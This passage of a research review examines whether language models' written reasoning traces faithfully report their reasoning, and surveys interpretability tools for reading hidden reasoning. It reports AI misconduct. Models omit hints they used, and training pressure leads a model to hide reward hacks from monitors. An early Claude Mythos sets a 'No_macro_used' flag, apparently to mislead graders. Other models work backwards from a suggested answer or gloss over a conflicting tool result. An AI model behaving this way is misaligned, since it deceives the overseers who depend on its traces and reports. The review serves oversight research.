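One method looks at attention, which each layer divides among many heads working in parallel. For each head, the researchers averaged the attention that every sentence received from later ones, leaving out pairs of sentences fewer than four apart. Some heads, which they call receiver heads, concentrated this attention on a few sentences. Planning, uncertainty and checking sentences received the most, and calculations received very little.

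A sentence's attention score correlated only weakly with its effect on later sentences, as measured by resampling (0.22 on average). Checking sentences attracted a lot of attention but had low counterfactual importance. Attention scores also partly reflect a sentence's position in the trace. Still, the attention heads seem to matter for reasoning. Disabling 512 of the model's 1,920 heads cut accuracy from 64.1% to 27.7% when the researchers chose the most selective heads, and to 37.3% when they mostly chose others from the same layers.

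The other method, masking, blocks all later attention to a sentence and measures how much the model's predictions change in each sentence that follows. It is meant to isolate direct effects. For example, if a plan affects the answer only through the calculation it leads to, resampling would count that effect, but masking should mostly leave it out. The two methods' scores correlated at 0.20 on average, and at 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart.

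The three methods agree on the broad types of sentence that matter, since all three point toward plans and doubts. The low correlations between them mean that they often disagree about individual sentences, so Bogdan and colleagues' presentation of the results as consistent is fair only for the broad types. Resampling deserves the most trust because the model writes every replacement itself, whereas masking puts the network in a state that never occurs in normal use.

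### Editing a trace by hand

Many earlier studies deleted a step or inserted an error and checked whether the answer changed. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* points out that an edited trace may be unlike anything the model would write. If the answer changes, the cause could be the unusual text rather than the missing step. An unchanged answer is ambiguous too, because the model may have corrected the error or filled in the missing step.

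Reasoning models are very good at such repairs. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), von Recum, Girrbach and Akata changed the reasoning traces of nine open reasoning models in seven ways, such as adding a wrong step, inserting a paragraph from Wikipedia or paraphrasing the reasoning so far. They made each change at five points in a trace and sampled eight continuations. A model counted as robust on a problem if at least five of the eight reached the right answer.

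Most models were robust nearly all the time, especially the larger ones. In one mathematics trace, the researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying two-digit numbers by 9. The model then wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the problem. The false rule clearly affected what the model wrote next, but a test based only on the final answer would show no effect. Recovery was also easier because the researchers kept only problems that every model had already solved.

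Recovery often took a lot of extra text. Inserting a Wikipedia paragraph lengthened the rest of the trace by 53% to 665%, depending on the model.

Paraphrasing was meant to preserve the content, but it caused the most consistent drop in accuracy, probably because it removed expressions of doubt. About 15% of sentences in ordinary traces expressed doubt, compared with 7% in the paraphrased passages and 8% in what the models wrote next. In seven of the nine models, paraphrasing also shortened the traces by 22 to 62%. Adding "Wait" after a disturbance helped on logic problems, mostly by about three percentage points or less, but by 20.5 points when it was added early on after text from an unrelated reasoning trace. A paraphrase is therefore not a neutral control in experiments on reasoning, even if it keeps every logical step.

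Later steps may also matter less than earlier ones. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, put an error into one step, such as changing 15 × 2 = 30 to 15 × 2 = 32. They deleted everything after it and measured how much the model's preference for the correct answer fell:

drop = 100 × (L(clean) − L(corrupted)) / |L(clean)|

L is the model's score for the best correct token minus its score for the best incorrect one. (The researchers divide L by a constant for each model, but this cancels out.) A drop of 100 means the model's preference for the correct answer disappeared, and a negative drop means the error strengthened that preference.

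The three models tested had 6.7 to 9 billion parameters, and none was trained as a reasoning model. On grade-school mathematics, the average drop ranged from 61 to 97, so the answers depended heavily on the written steps. On a set of logic problems, Gemma 2 9B answered 99% correctly but had an average drop of −52.5. Its written steps seemed to interfere with an answer it could already produce.

Ye and colleagues report that the influence of the steps peaks 70 to 85% of the way through a trace and then fades. But in their detailed results, the peak ranged from step 5 of 8 to step 16 of 16, which left no later steps in which influence could fade. They also define the peak as the step with the largest average drop (excluding the first step), so later steps have smaller drops by definition. And because they delete everything after the error, a small drop may only mean that the earlier steps had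 already determined the answer. Fading influence is plausible, since a model often keeps writing after it has found the answer, but this experiment is weak evidence for a general cutoff.

### Comparing influence with logical support

None of these methods checks whether the steps that influence a conclusion are the ones that justify it. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, try to do this with a graph. A language model links each step to a smallest set of earlier steps from which it follows. The researchers then measure how much the tested model's prediction of each step depends on that set, and how much it depends on the rest of the earlier trace. Their score for the whole trace is:

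unfaithfulness = D₁ / (D₁ + D₂)

D₂ is the total dependence on steps that provide logical support, and D₁ is the additional dependence on other steps. A second score, inefficiency, is the share of all dependence that goes into writing steps with no logical path to the answer.

Suppose a trace states in one sentence that a company started in 1987 and in the next that it has offices in nine countries, then subtracts 1987 from the current year to get 39. The subtraction follows from those two years. If hiding the sentence about offices changes how likely the model is to write the subtraction, that dependence adds to D₁. The sentence about offices has no logical path to the answer, so any use the model made of earlier text to write it counts as inefficient.

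To test the scores, Liu and colleagues gave a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model its own earlier answer, told it that an expert agreed, and instructed it not to mention this. Unfaithfulness at the final answer rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on one set of mathematics problems and from 2.9% to 6.2% on another. When they secretly supplied an outline of the solution instead, the score for the whole trace rose, most clearly on questions that combine several facts (from 26.0% to 32.8%). The scores therefore rise roughly where the hidden help was given, though mostly by small amounts.

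Neither score was consistently related to whether the answer was correct. When the models answered again without the steps that led nowhere, accuracy changed by at most half a percentage point in eight of ten tests. This fits the view that dependence and correctness are separate properties. However, the method is limited as a way to study reasoning quality because its graph has no proper place for an invalid step, which doesn't follow from any set of earlier steps.

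### Four criteria for faithfulness

Dependence is only part of faithfulness, which is whether a trace correctly reports what caused the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* breaks this down into four criteria:

- Causal relevance: each step makes a difference, so replacing it with its opposite would change the conclusion.
- Causal dependence: the conclusion comes from the stated reasoning and not from some other cause.
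- Completeness: the trace discloses all the critical causes of the answer, though not every internal computation.
- Soundness: the reasoning follows the appropriate standards, such as those of logic or law.

The paper calls soundness "not a strict requirement", because a model can itself reason incorrectly, but then treats all four criteria as necessary for faithfulness. If soundness were necessary, a trace that accurately reported a model's bad argument could not be faithful. It makes more sense to treat soundness as part of reasoning quality and to judge faithfulness by the other three criteria.

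A step can fail the relevance criterion even if the model reported its reasoning accurately. If a model has two independent ways of reaching the same answer and accurately reports one of them, changing a step in the reported route might make no difference because the other route still works.

### What hint tests measure

The most common test of completeness is to plant a hint. A researcher asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint toward a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors C. If the model switches to C, the hint presumably caused the switch, and a complete trace should mention it. In a 2025 experiment that *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* cites, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces acknowledged the use of the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. Internal evidence has also shown a model working backwards from a hinted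 answer while its trace presented the result as a normal calculation.

The rate depends heavily on the type of hint and the grader. In a different experiment, R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested newer models and reports an average of 69.7%, ranging from 35.5% to 79.4% across types of hint, with a Claude Sonnet model as the grader. For hints that test sycophancy, a tendency to agree with people, the Sonnet grader classified 53.9% of traces as acknowledging the hint, while a separate automatic pipeline classified 97.3% that way.

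Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that these tests mistake incomplete traces for unfaithful ones. A short text can't include everything that influenced an answer, so leaving out the hint doesn't prove that the written reasoning played no part. To test this, they split the effect of the hint in two:

direct effect = P(C | hint, ordinary trace) − P(C | no hint, ordinary trace)

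indirect effect = P(C | no hint, hinted trace) − P(C | no hint, ordinary trace)

Suppose the model gives C a probability of 0.10 with no hint and its ordinary trace, which is the one it writes without the hint. Adding the hint but keeping that trace raises the probability to 0.30, so the direct effect is 0.20. Leaving the hint out but substituting the hinted trace, which the model writes when it has the hint, raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.50, so the indirect effect is 0.40.

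Zaman and Srivastava calculated these effects for traces that did not mention the hint. In three small models, the indirect effect of the professor's opinion was reliably above zero on every set of questions. Results for two larger models were more mixed, and one of them had some negative indirect effects. They also ran a simpler test, replacing each trace that a hint test had flagged as unfaithful with three dots. This changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 72% in the larger models. The language model that flagged the traces was often wrong about whether they mentioned the hint, but the result held when they kept only traces with none of the hint's words.

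This is good evidence that the answers depended on the traces, but it doesn't show that the traces stated the real reasons for the answers. A model that follows the professor's hint can write a one-sided argument for C, and that argument will make C more likely. Such a trace meets the criterion of relevance but not completeness, and it would still mislead readers about why the model chose C.

Zaman and Srivastava's other main argument is weaker. They sampled many traces for each question and calculated the chance that at least one mentioned the hint. For one model, that chance reached almost 90% with 16 traces. But if each trace had an independent 10% chance of mentioning the hint, the figure for 16 traces would already be 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%. For two other types of hint, the figure barely rose as the number of traces increased. They take this as a sign that the measure distinguishes incomplete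 traces from unfaithful ones, but the figure would also barely rise if traces almost never mentioned the hint. Someone monitoring a model also usually has only one trace to read.

### When training penalizes the trace

Training can make traces less complete. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the effect of accidentally applying a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning reward in training through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. Cheng (2026) quotes the figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. They come from a small training run that was not part of any released model.

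The model discussed shortcuts less openly during the run, and terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent. But the share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, and solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about the same, so the penalty probably caused the change.

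These figures measure different things. If the solution features track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were about 126 at the end. The trace would have mentioned 89 of the 100 and 80 of the 126, which is still most of them. But a monitor that counted suspicious words would have made hacking appear to fall by more than half when it had increased.

In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) use the case to explain why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. The case was one small run, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other models. The same risk would apply if a developer trained a model to get high scores from a tool that rates the quality of written reasoning. The model might learn to write better-looking traces without reasoning any better.

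### Good traces and faithful traces

A trace can be faithful or good without being both. Suppose a model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12. The third side is 13, so the perimeter is 30.

| What the model does | Good argument? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| Calculates 13 for the third side and uses it to get 30 | Yes | Yes |
| Adds 5 and 12 to get 17 for the third side, and uses it to get 34 | No | Yes |
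| Takes 30 from a hint, then writes a correct derivation without mentioning the hint | Yes | No |
| Writes 16 for the third side, but adds 13 instead and gets 30 | No | No |

The trace that leads to 34 is a bad argument, but it is useful to read because the written mistake caused the wrong answer. Replacing 17 with 13 would probably fix it. The derivation written after a hint is harder to catch, because it would pass a proof checker and get full marks from a human grader. Testing whether the answer depends on the written steps could raise suspicion, because the model would probably still answer 30 if a researcher replaced one of them.

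But an unchanged answer would not prove that the model had used a hint. The model may recall the third side of a 5-12-13 triangle whatever it has written, because that triangle is so common in textbooks. Dependence tests are more informative on problems that the model can't solve in a single forward pass, because it then has to use at least some of what it writes. On easier problems, the reasoning may take place entirely in the activations, where no experiment on the text alone can show how it works.

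## Reading reasoning that is not written down

Models are getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps in a row a model can carry out without writing anything down. A model that can fit more steps into a single pass needs to write less, and its trace may leave out more of the reasoning.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI link part of this trend to better base models. They measured the quality of a base model by its perplexity, which is low when the model predicts text well. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity and some changes to the architecture improved models' ability to reason without a trace. Reinforcement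 learning and model-generated training data instead gave models more control over what their traces contain. The researchers call these abilities imperfect proxies for how well an observer can monitor a model, but they conclude that monitoring through traces will get harder as models become more intelligent.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects more evidence for the link with perplexity. If the link is causal, developers can hardly avoid the effect, since the basic training task is to predict text well. Architecture is more of a choice. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* (2026) describes a technique that improved OpenAI's Astra model but also made it reveal less of its thinking. According to draganover, Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times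 for each token and so gets more steps out of one pass.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports the same trend at Anthropic, where Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has changed direction. Its main goal used to be a full account of how networks work, built by breaking them into interpretable components. It now favors research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months, including ways to monitor a model's activations directly. Some of these tools already support monitors that Anthropic runs in production, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defense. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) had already described a similar shift at Google DeepMind.

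The change makes sense for safety, but it may help less with studying reasoning quality. A safety monitor can be useful even if it shows only which ideas are active in a model, such as the idea that someone is testing it. Judging reasoning also requires knowing how one idea led to another, which is closer to the older goal of explaining mechanisms.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presents attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another, for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model. When the model adds 36 and 59 without writing any steps, one path estimates the size of the sum while another works out the last digit. Suppose the estimate puts the sum between 88 and 97. The other path gets a final 5 from the 6 and the 9, so the sum must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5.

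When someone asks the model how it got 95, it describes the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing it in a single pass.

Both methods are sound, so a grader would find nothing wrong with the explanation. But the methods should fail in different ways. Forgetting to carry the 1 gives 85. The model could also get 85 if its estimate were ten too low, but if its estimate were ten too high, it would get 105, which forgetting to carry can't produce. A person who relied on the model's explanation would therefore misjudge which errors to expect.

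The graphs can also help distinguish a real calculation from an invented one. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the researchers found features for an intermediate step, the square root of 64. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, which the model can't easily compute, it sometimes wrote that it had done the calculation, but the researchers found no evidence that it had.

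If the user also suggested a wrong answer, the model sometimes worked backwards from it. Suppose the task is to multiply the cosine by 5, and the user suggests that the result is 4. The model can divide 4 by 5 to get 0.8, present 0.8 as the cosine, and then multiply it by 5 to reach 4. The written solution looks ordinary, but the graph shows the suggested answer influencing the intermediate value, when the intermediate value should determine the answer. Hint tests on written traces can show that a hint changed the answer, but not that the model derived its intermediate steps from the hint.

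The researchers also tested some of the graphs by changing features. In one test, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph had features for Texas between those for Dallas and those for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model used the state to find the capital and had not just memorized that Dallas goes with Austin.

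The method is slow, however. Understanding a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human effort, and reasoning models write thousands of words. The graphs are also incomplete. This weakens the negative finding about the cosine, because the model might have done some calculation that the graph left out. The evidence for backwards reasoning is better because it rests on an influence that the researchers found.

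### The Jacobian lens

A lens is much faster. It takes the activations at one token and one layer and returns a ranked list of words. The simplest lens treats a middle layer as if it were the last one and applies the model's final step, which converts activations into scores for each token. This ignores what the later layers would have done to the activations.

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, includes an estimate of what the later layers do. A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Each entry gives the change in one number near the end of the network for a tiny change in one number at the middle layer. The slopes differ from one context to the next, so the researchers calculate them at a large number of token positions and take the average. In outline, the lens then scores words like this:

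word scores = U × J̄ × h

Here h is the list of activations at the middle layer, J̄ is the average Jacobian, and U is the table the model uses to turn its final activations into token scores. J̄ is a linear map, so it only multiplies and adds, and it is the same for every prompt. A word gets a high score if activations like these tend to make the model more likely to produce it, whether or not the model is about to do so. On the Dallas question, a good lens would show "Texas" in the middle layers even though the model's answer is "Austin".

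When some positions give very noisy slopes, averaging can produce a slope with the wrong sign. Suppose a researcher sorts the positions into three equal groups. Raising one of the middle numbers increases the score for "Texas" by 2 in one group and by 3 in another, but lowers it by 8 in the third, which is noisy. The average is −1, so the lens would treat a high value as evidence against Texas. Without the noisy group, the average is 2.5.

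The J++ lens (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*) makes roughly this correction. It groups similar activations at each layer, calculates a separate Jacobian for each group and combines the Jacobians with learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard the groups that give poor results. The method also calculates the slopes in a way meant to work better in early layers, and filters out words that appear for no good reason. The result is still one linear map per layer, so it is no harder to use than the original.

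Ayonrinde and Lindsey tested how reliably the lens found the intermediate values a model uses in its reasoning, such as the state in the Dallas question. It found them more reliably than the original lens and one other variant. They ask readers to treat the work like preliminary results a colleague shares at a lab meeting, so the size of the improvement may change.

Anthropic says the study that introduced the lens revealed a "mental workspace" in Claude, which holds thoughts that don't appear in the output. That may be a fair name for a set of concepts that the model could report but doesn't. But the lens returns separate words, so a reader who sees "Dallas", "Texas" and "Austin" has to guess how they are connected. The lens also can't easily show concepts that no single token expresses, such as "follows from".

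### Natural language autoencoders

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a tool that describes the activations at one token and one layer in whole sentences, which can express connections between ideas. The tool has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns the activations into a short text, and the reconstructor tries to recover the original activations from that text alone.

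1. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and asked it to describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They trained the verbalizer to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the descriptions.
2. They then took new activations and had the verbalizer write several hundred tokens about each one.
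3. The reconstructor turned each text back into activations, and the researchers measured the error.
4. They adjusted the reconstructor to reduce the error directly. They trained the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error and a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behavior.

The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − R(text)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

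R(text) is the reconstruction and h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The first round of training typically gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4, and joint training raised them to between 0.6 and 0.8.

This procedure doesn't reward explanations for being true, or even readable. In early experiments without the first step, some verbalizers began producing garbled text while the reconstruction improved, presumably because the two parts had developed a private code. The finished versions don't seem to do this, since paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points or translating them into French reduced the score only slightly.

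The explanations contain many false statements. For example, a verbalizer working on a passage about Korean history named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were more accurate than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. This is some evidence that the accurate parts carry information from the activations, but the pattern was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

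Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether an explanation describes something that affects the output. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and had it write a rhyming line. At the end of the first line, before the model had begun the next one, the explanation already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the explanation and edited related words to match. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and used the difference between the results as a steering vector. The steering worked only about half the time, making the model end its line with "mouse" or "house", and it sometimes produced nonsense. Even when it worked, the vector might have promoted the word "mouse" without changing any plan.

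Another experiment avoids that objection. The model had to give a random odd number, but its instructions implied that even numbers would earn a reward, and it almost always gave an even number. The researchers edited the explanation so that even numbers would earn a penalty, then steered the model with the difference between the two versions. The model gave odd numbers more often, although the edit was about rewards rather than any particular number. However, the model's original behavior depended on small details of the prompt and did not seem to occur in the public version.

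### Whether the verbalizer reads or guesses

The main objection to verbalizers is that they may report what anyone could work out from the input. A verbalizer is a full language model, so if an activation reveals that the text is about a company founded in 1987 and that the year is 2026, the verbalizer could do the subtraction itself and write that the model is thinking of 39. It would give the same explanation whether or not the model had worked out the company's age.

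The first round of training makes this worry more serious. Claude Opus 4.5 never saw the activations, so its descriptions were guesses based on the text. Training on them taught the verbalizer to write what a well-informed reader would expect a model to be thinking. Later training rewards information that helps rebuild the activations, but a plausible guess about the text will often help with that too.

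Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a language model with the full input would probably score well on all the tests they used to track the verbalizer's progress. They also call it a serious concern that the verbalizer could infer things the activations do not contain. Checking an explanation for plausibility doesn't solve the problem because, as *how robust are natural language autoencoders* points out, an implausible explanation is unlikely to be true but can't be ruled out.

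This objection applies to one of the most striking findings. An early version of Claude Mythos was told not to use macros in a program. It used one anyway and added a line that set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. The verbalizer's explanations described this as a trick to mislead whoever graded the work, though nothing in the model's output mentioned such a plan. The explanation may be right, but a person who read the program would probably suspect the same thing, so the verbalizer could have inferred it from the program alone.

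Evidence that a verbalizer reads activations is more convincing when the activations change and the input doesn't. Researchers testing whether Opus 4.6 treated prompts as evaluations kept the prompts the same and steered the model toward or away from the idea that it was being evaluated. On all six evaluations, the verbalizer's explanations mentioned evaluation more often after steering toward the idea and less often after steering away. A verbalizer that only guessed from the prompt would not have shown this difference. The result supports using the verbalizer to detect one concept, but it doesn't show that the verbalizer can follow an argument.

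A similar test for reasoning would use a model's mistakes. If a model is about to write that the company is 49 years old, a verbalizer that reads the activations should report 49, while one that does the subtraction itself would report the correct answer, 39. Researchers would have to run the test before the model writes the number, since afterward the wrong answer would be part of the input.

The computation required is another obstacle to using verbalizers on long traces. The tool generates around 500 tokens for every activation it explains, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token in a text longer than about ten thousand tokens. Users therefore have to choose which parts of a long trace to examine, and may miss the step that mattered.

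### Models built to reason in vectors

Latent reasoning models don't write out their reasoning. They feed their final activations back in as the next input without first converting them to a token. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) studied two designs, Coconut and CODI, which both learn from written solutions. Coconut is trained by replacing the written steps with hidden ones, one at a time, while CODI is trained to match the activations of a model that writes its steps.

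The researchers trained versions based on GPT-2 Small and on Llama 3.2 1B, each with six hidden steps. These are the accuracies for the Llama versions on school arithmetic and on ProsQA, a set of puzzles about which categories something belongs to:

| How the model answers | Arithmetic | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 30.1% | 87.8% |
| After written steps | 59.4% | 95.2% |
| After hidden steps (Coconut) | 35.7% | 97.6% |
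| After hidden steps (CODI) | 56.0% | 99.0% |

In the table, hidden steps appear to work better than written ones on the puzzles, but that advantage probably came from the training. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe cut the hidden reasoning short, the models' answers to the puzzles hardly ever changed, even with no hidden steps left. They then trained models that could answer in all three ways after learning from the same data. On two sets of logic puzzles, hidden steps made no difference for Coconut and a difference of at most 0.4 points for CODI. Earlier researchers had proposed that Coconut's hidden steps explore many paths at once, but a tool that decoded such a search from these steps would have been explaining something the answers didn't depend on.

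For arithmetic, however, the models did need some of their hidden steps. To read them, Dilgren and Wiegreffe converted each hidden step into token scores and kept the ten highest-ranked tokens. They then searched backward from the answer for a complete correct solution. In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes for a crossword and 5 for a sudoku, and solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The top token was 30 at one hidden step, 40 at a later one and 70 at the last, which matches 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70.

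At best, the search found a correct solution in 65 to 93% of the problems that the models answered correctly. It succeeded less often when the answer was wrong. The high rate is encouraging, but some matches could be coincidences, because the search could choose from ten tokens at each hidden step and most problems had several acceptable solutions.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe also developed a stricter method that doesn't require knowing the solution in advance. It generates a possible calculation for a hidden step, then changes the prompt and checks whether the tokens change as they would if that calculation were correct. For example, if the prompt said Carmen had solved 4 crosswords, the hidden 30 should become 40. The method found a verified solution for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones.

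That difference makes readability a possible sign of good reasoning, which is unusual among tools for reading activations. But when the tool finds no solution, the model may have had no coherent method, or it may have used one the tool couldn't decode. The wrong answers also probably came from harder problems, so part of the difference may reflect difficulty, as with probes that predict correctness.

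These results may not carry over to large models. The hidden steps were readable in models that had learned them from written solutions, and that training encourages each hidden step to resemble a written one. If a model developed hidden reasoning only through rewards for correct answers, its training would not encourage this resemblance. A looped transformer also repeats its layers within a single token, so its intermediate states need not correspond to written steps.

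### From concepts to inferences

Most of these tools show which concepts are active, which is information about content rather than reasoning. When a model gives the age of a company, for example, a lens might find 1987, 2026 and 39 in its activations. Those numbers could be active because the model subtracted 1987 from 2026, or because it recalled an article about the company's 39th anniversary and the founding year along with it. The list of numbers alone doesn't show whether the model used reasoning or recall.

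A verbalizer could write that the model is thinking of 39 because the company started in 1987, but the verbalizer may have added that causal link itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their tool cannot yet show how representations combine across layers or what algorithms a model uses.

To show that the model inferred 39 from 1987, a researcher would need to change the internal representation of the founding year and see whether the age changes to match. If the model calculates the age, changing 1987 to 1997 should change the answer to 29, whereas a memorized age would stay at 39. The researcher would have to try many years and check that the answers are consistent with subtraction, since the model may have memorized some pairs of years and ages. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's stricter method uses the same principle but changes the prompt instead of the activations.

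Attribution graphs come closer to showing inferences than the other tools because they estimate influence as well as listing concepts. In the Dallas experiment, changing the intermediate conclusion made the model output the capital that follows from the new one. The wrong-hint example is even more relevant to reasoning quality. An honest solution and a backwards one could both involve 4, 5 and 0.8, so a list of active concepts would not distinguish them. The graph shows the direction of influence, which is where the backwards solution goes wrong.

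Verbalizers can help researchers decide where to draw an attribution graph. In one case, Opus 4.6 had to use a tool for a calculation whose correct answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The verbalizer's explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and later relied on that result. An attribution graph supported this. It contained features for numbers ending in 91 while the model was still reading the question, and these influenced the reported answer more than the tool's 492 did. The graph therefore identified which source the answer came from, but it can't show whether the model was right to trust its own result or should have mentioned the conflict, which are questions about reasoning quality.

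An influence is also not the same as a logical relation. Consider two arguments:

- All roses are flowers, and all flowers are plants, so all roses are plants.
- All roses are plants, and all flowers are plants, so all roses are flowers.

Only the first is valid. But if a model accepted both, the graphs might look much alike, with connections from each premise to the verdict. They would show that the premises mattered, but not that the model had combined them by a good rule. Recognizing a valid form also requires matching the terms in one premise with those in the other. A network probably does some of this through its attention patterns, and attribution graphs don't explain how those patterns form. The best evidence would again come from changing the premises in many ways and checking whether the verdict changes only when it should.

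In a long argument, a model may draw a conclusion in one pass and use it a thousand tokens later, so a researcher would have to connect the graphs of the two passes through everything the model computed and wrote in between.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues propose training future verbalizers to predict the results of patching experiments and to report which earlier tokens shaped an activation. That would at least direct the tool at relations, and it could take much less work than drawing a graph for every step. But a verbalizer trained on many subtraction problems might predict, without reading anything from the activations, that changing 1987 will change the age. To rule this out, researchers would need to test the verbalizer on models that look up the age instead of calculating it, where the correct prediction is that the age will not change.

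## How to test a tool that claims to measure reasoning

A tool can be very accurate and still measure something that only tends to accompany good reasoning, such as an easy problem or a believable conclusion. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified example from translation. Suppose that in a model's training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, and that one neuron is active whenever the model translates "the doctor" with a masculine word. The neuron might represent the profession or the gender, and a researcher can't tell which from more data of the same kind. The researcher needs sentences about female doctors or about men in other professions.

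In many reasoning datasets, valid steps also tend to have true conclusions, familiar wording and easy arithmetic. A good test has to deliberately separate validity from these other features.

### Six requirements

1. The tool beats a text-only baseline. Otherwise researchers may credit the activations with information that anyone could get from the written trace. Simple baselines can be surprisingly good: a rule that used only a trace's length located errors about as well as the probes did.
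2. Its scores survive paraphrase and planted cue words. This guards against detecting a style of writing, since a few inserted tokens were enough to activate many supposed reasoning features. Someone has to check that each paraphrase keeps the logic.
3. It still works when plausibility varies independently of validity. Otherwise the detector may have the same content effect as the models it is meant to judge.
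4. It transfers to another domain without retraining. A tool that fails may have learned which steps usually go wrong in one dataset.
5. It predicts what the model will do with new inputs. This guards against an explanation that fits only the examples it came from.
6. Changing the thing it measures changes the reasoning. If nothing changes, the tool may be reading a by-product that the model doesn't use.

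A tool that fails the first requirement adds nothing, but it could still measure validity. For example, a proof checker already judges formal proofs from the text alone, so no probe can beat it there.

Lee and colleagues note that on datasets for judging whether one sentence follows from another, models could often give the right label after seeing only one of the two sentences. A high score therefore didn't show that they had compared them. For the same reason, a validity detector should be tested against a baseline that reads only the conclusion.

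The sixth requirement matters most for a tool that claims to explain reasoning. A monitor could do without it as long as its predictions hold up, because a by-product can still be a reliable warning sign.

### Predicting behavior on new inputs

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, asked whether knowing how a model solves a task helps predict when it will fail. In one task, Llama 3 8B had to say whether an item's price was between two bounds. They located activations that represent the comparisons between the price and the bounds. For each new question, they copied these activations into runs on questions that the model answers correctly, and counted how often the model gave the output that the correct algorithm would give with the copied values.

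On ordinary prices, a standard probe at the last token of the prompt predicted the model's correctness better than this method did, with an AUROC of 0.955 against 0.907. When the researchers changed the currency format, the probe fell to 0.627 and the method only to 0.856. The method did best in eight of ten such shifts across five tasks. A probe trained on the right activations still fell to 0.693 when the currency changed, so finding them was not enough. Checking whether the activations still served their function seems to have mattered more.

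The method requires a known algorithm, which limits its use on open-ended reasoning. On exam questions from many subjects, where the researchers knew little about the mechanism, it did no better than the model's own confidence unless the questions changed. The tasks were also much shorter than a reasoning trace.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* that a good prediction doesn't require a correct causal explanation. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. Every string in the training data either had properly nested parentheses, such as "(())", or had unequal numbers of opening and closing ones. A model could get everything right by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts. A string such as "())(()" shows which rule the model learned, because the counts are equal but the nesting is wrong.

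Models with attention heads that tracked violations of the nesting rule in familiar strings usually applied the rule to the new strings too. But when the researchers replaced the attention patterns with uniform attention, models with one type of these heads got better at applying the rule. These heads predicted the behavior but hindered it, so they would pass the fifth requirement and fail the sixth.

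The same intervention reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and new strings were weakly correlated (0.24). An intervention that has no effect on familiar problems may therefore still affect performance on unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues could find these patterns because they had hundreds of models trained on the same task. Training that many large reasoning models would be far too expensive.

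### Sources of ground truth

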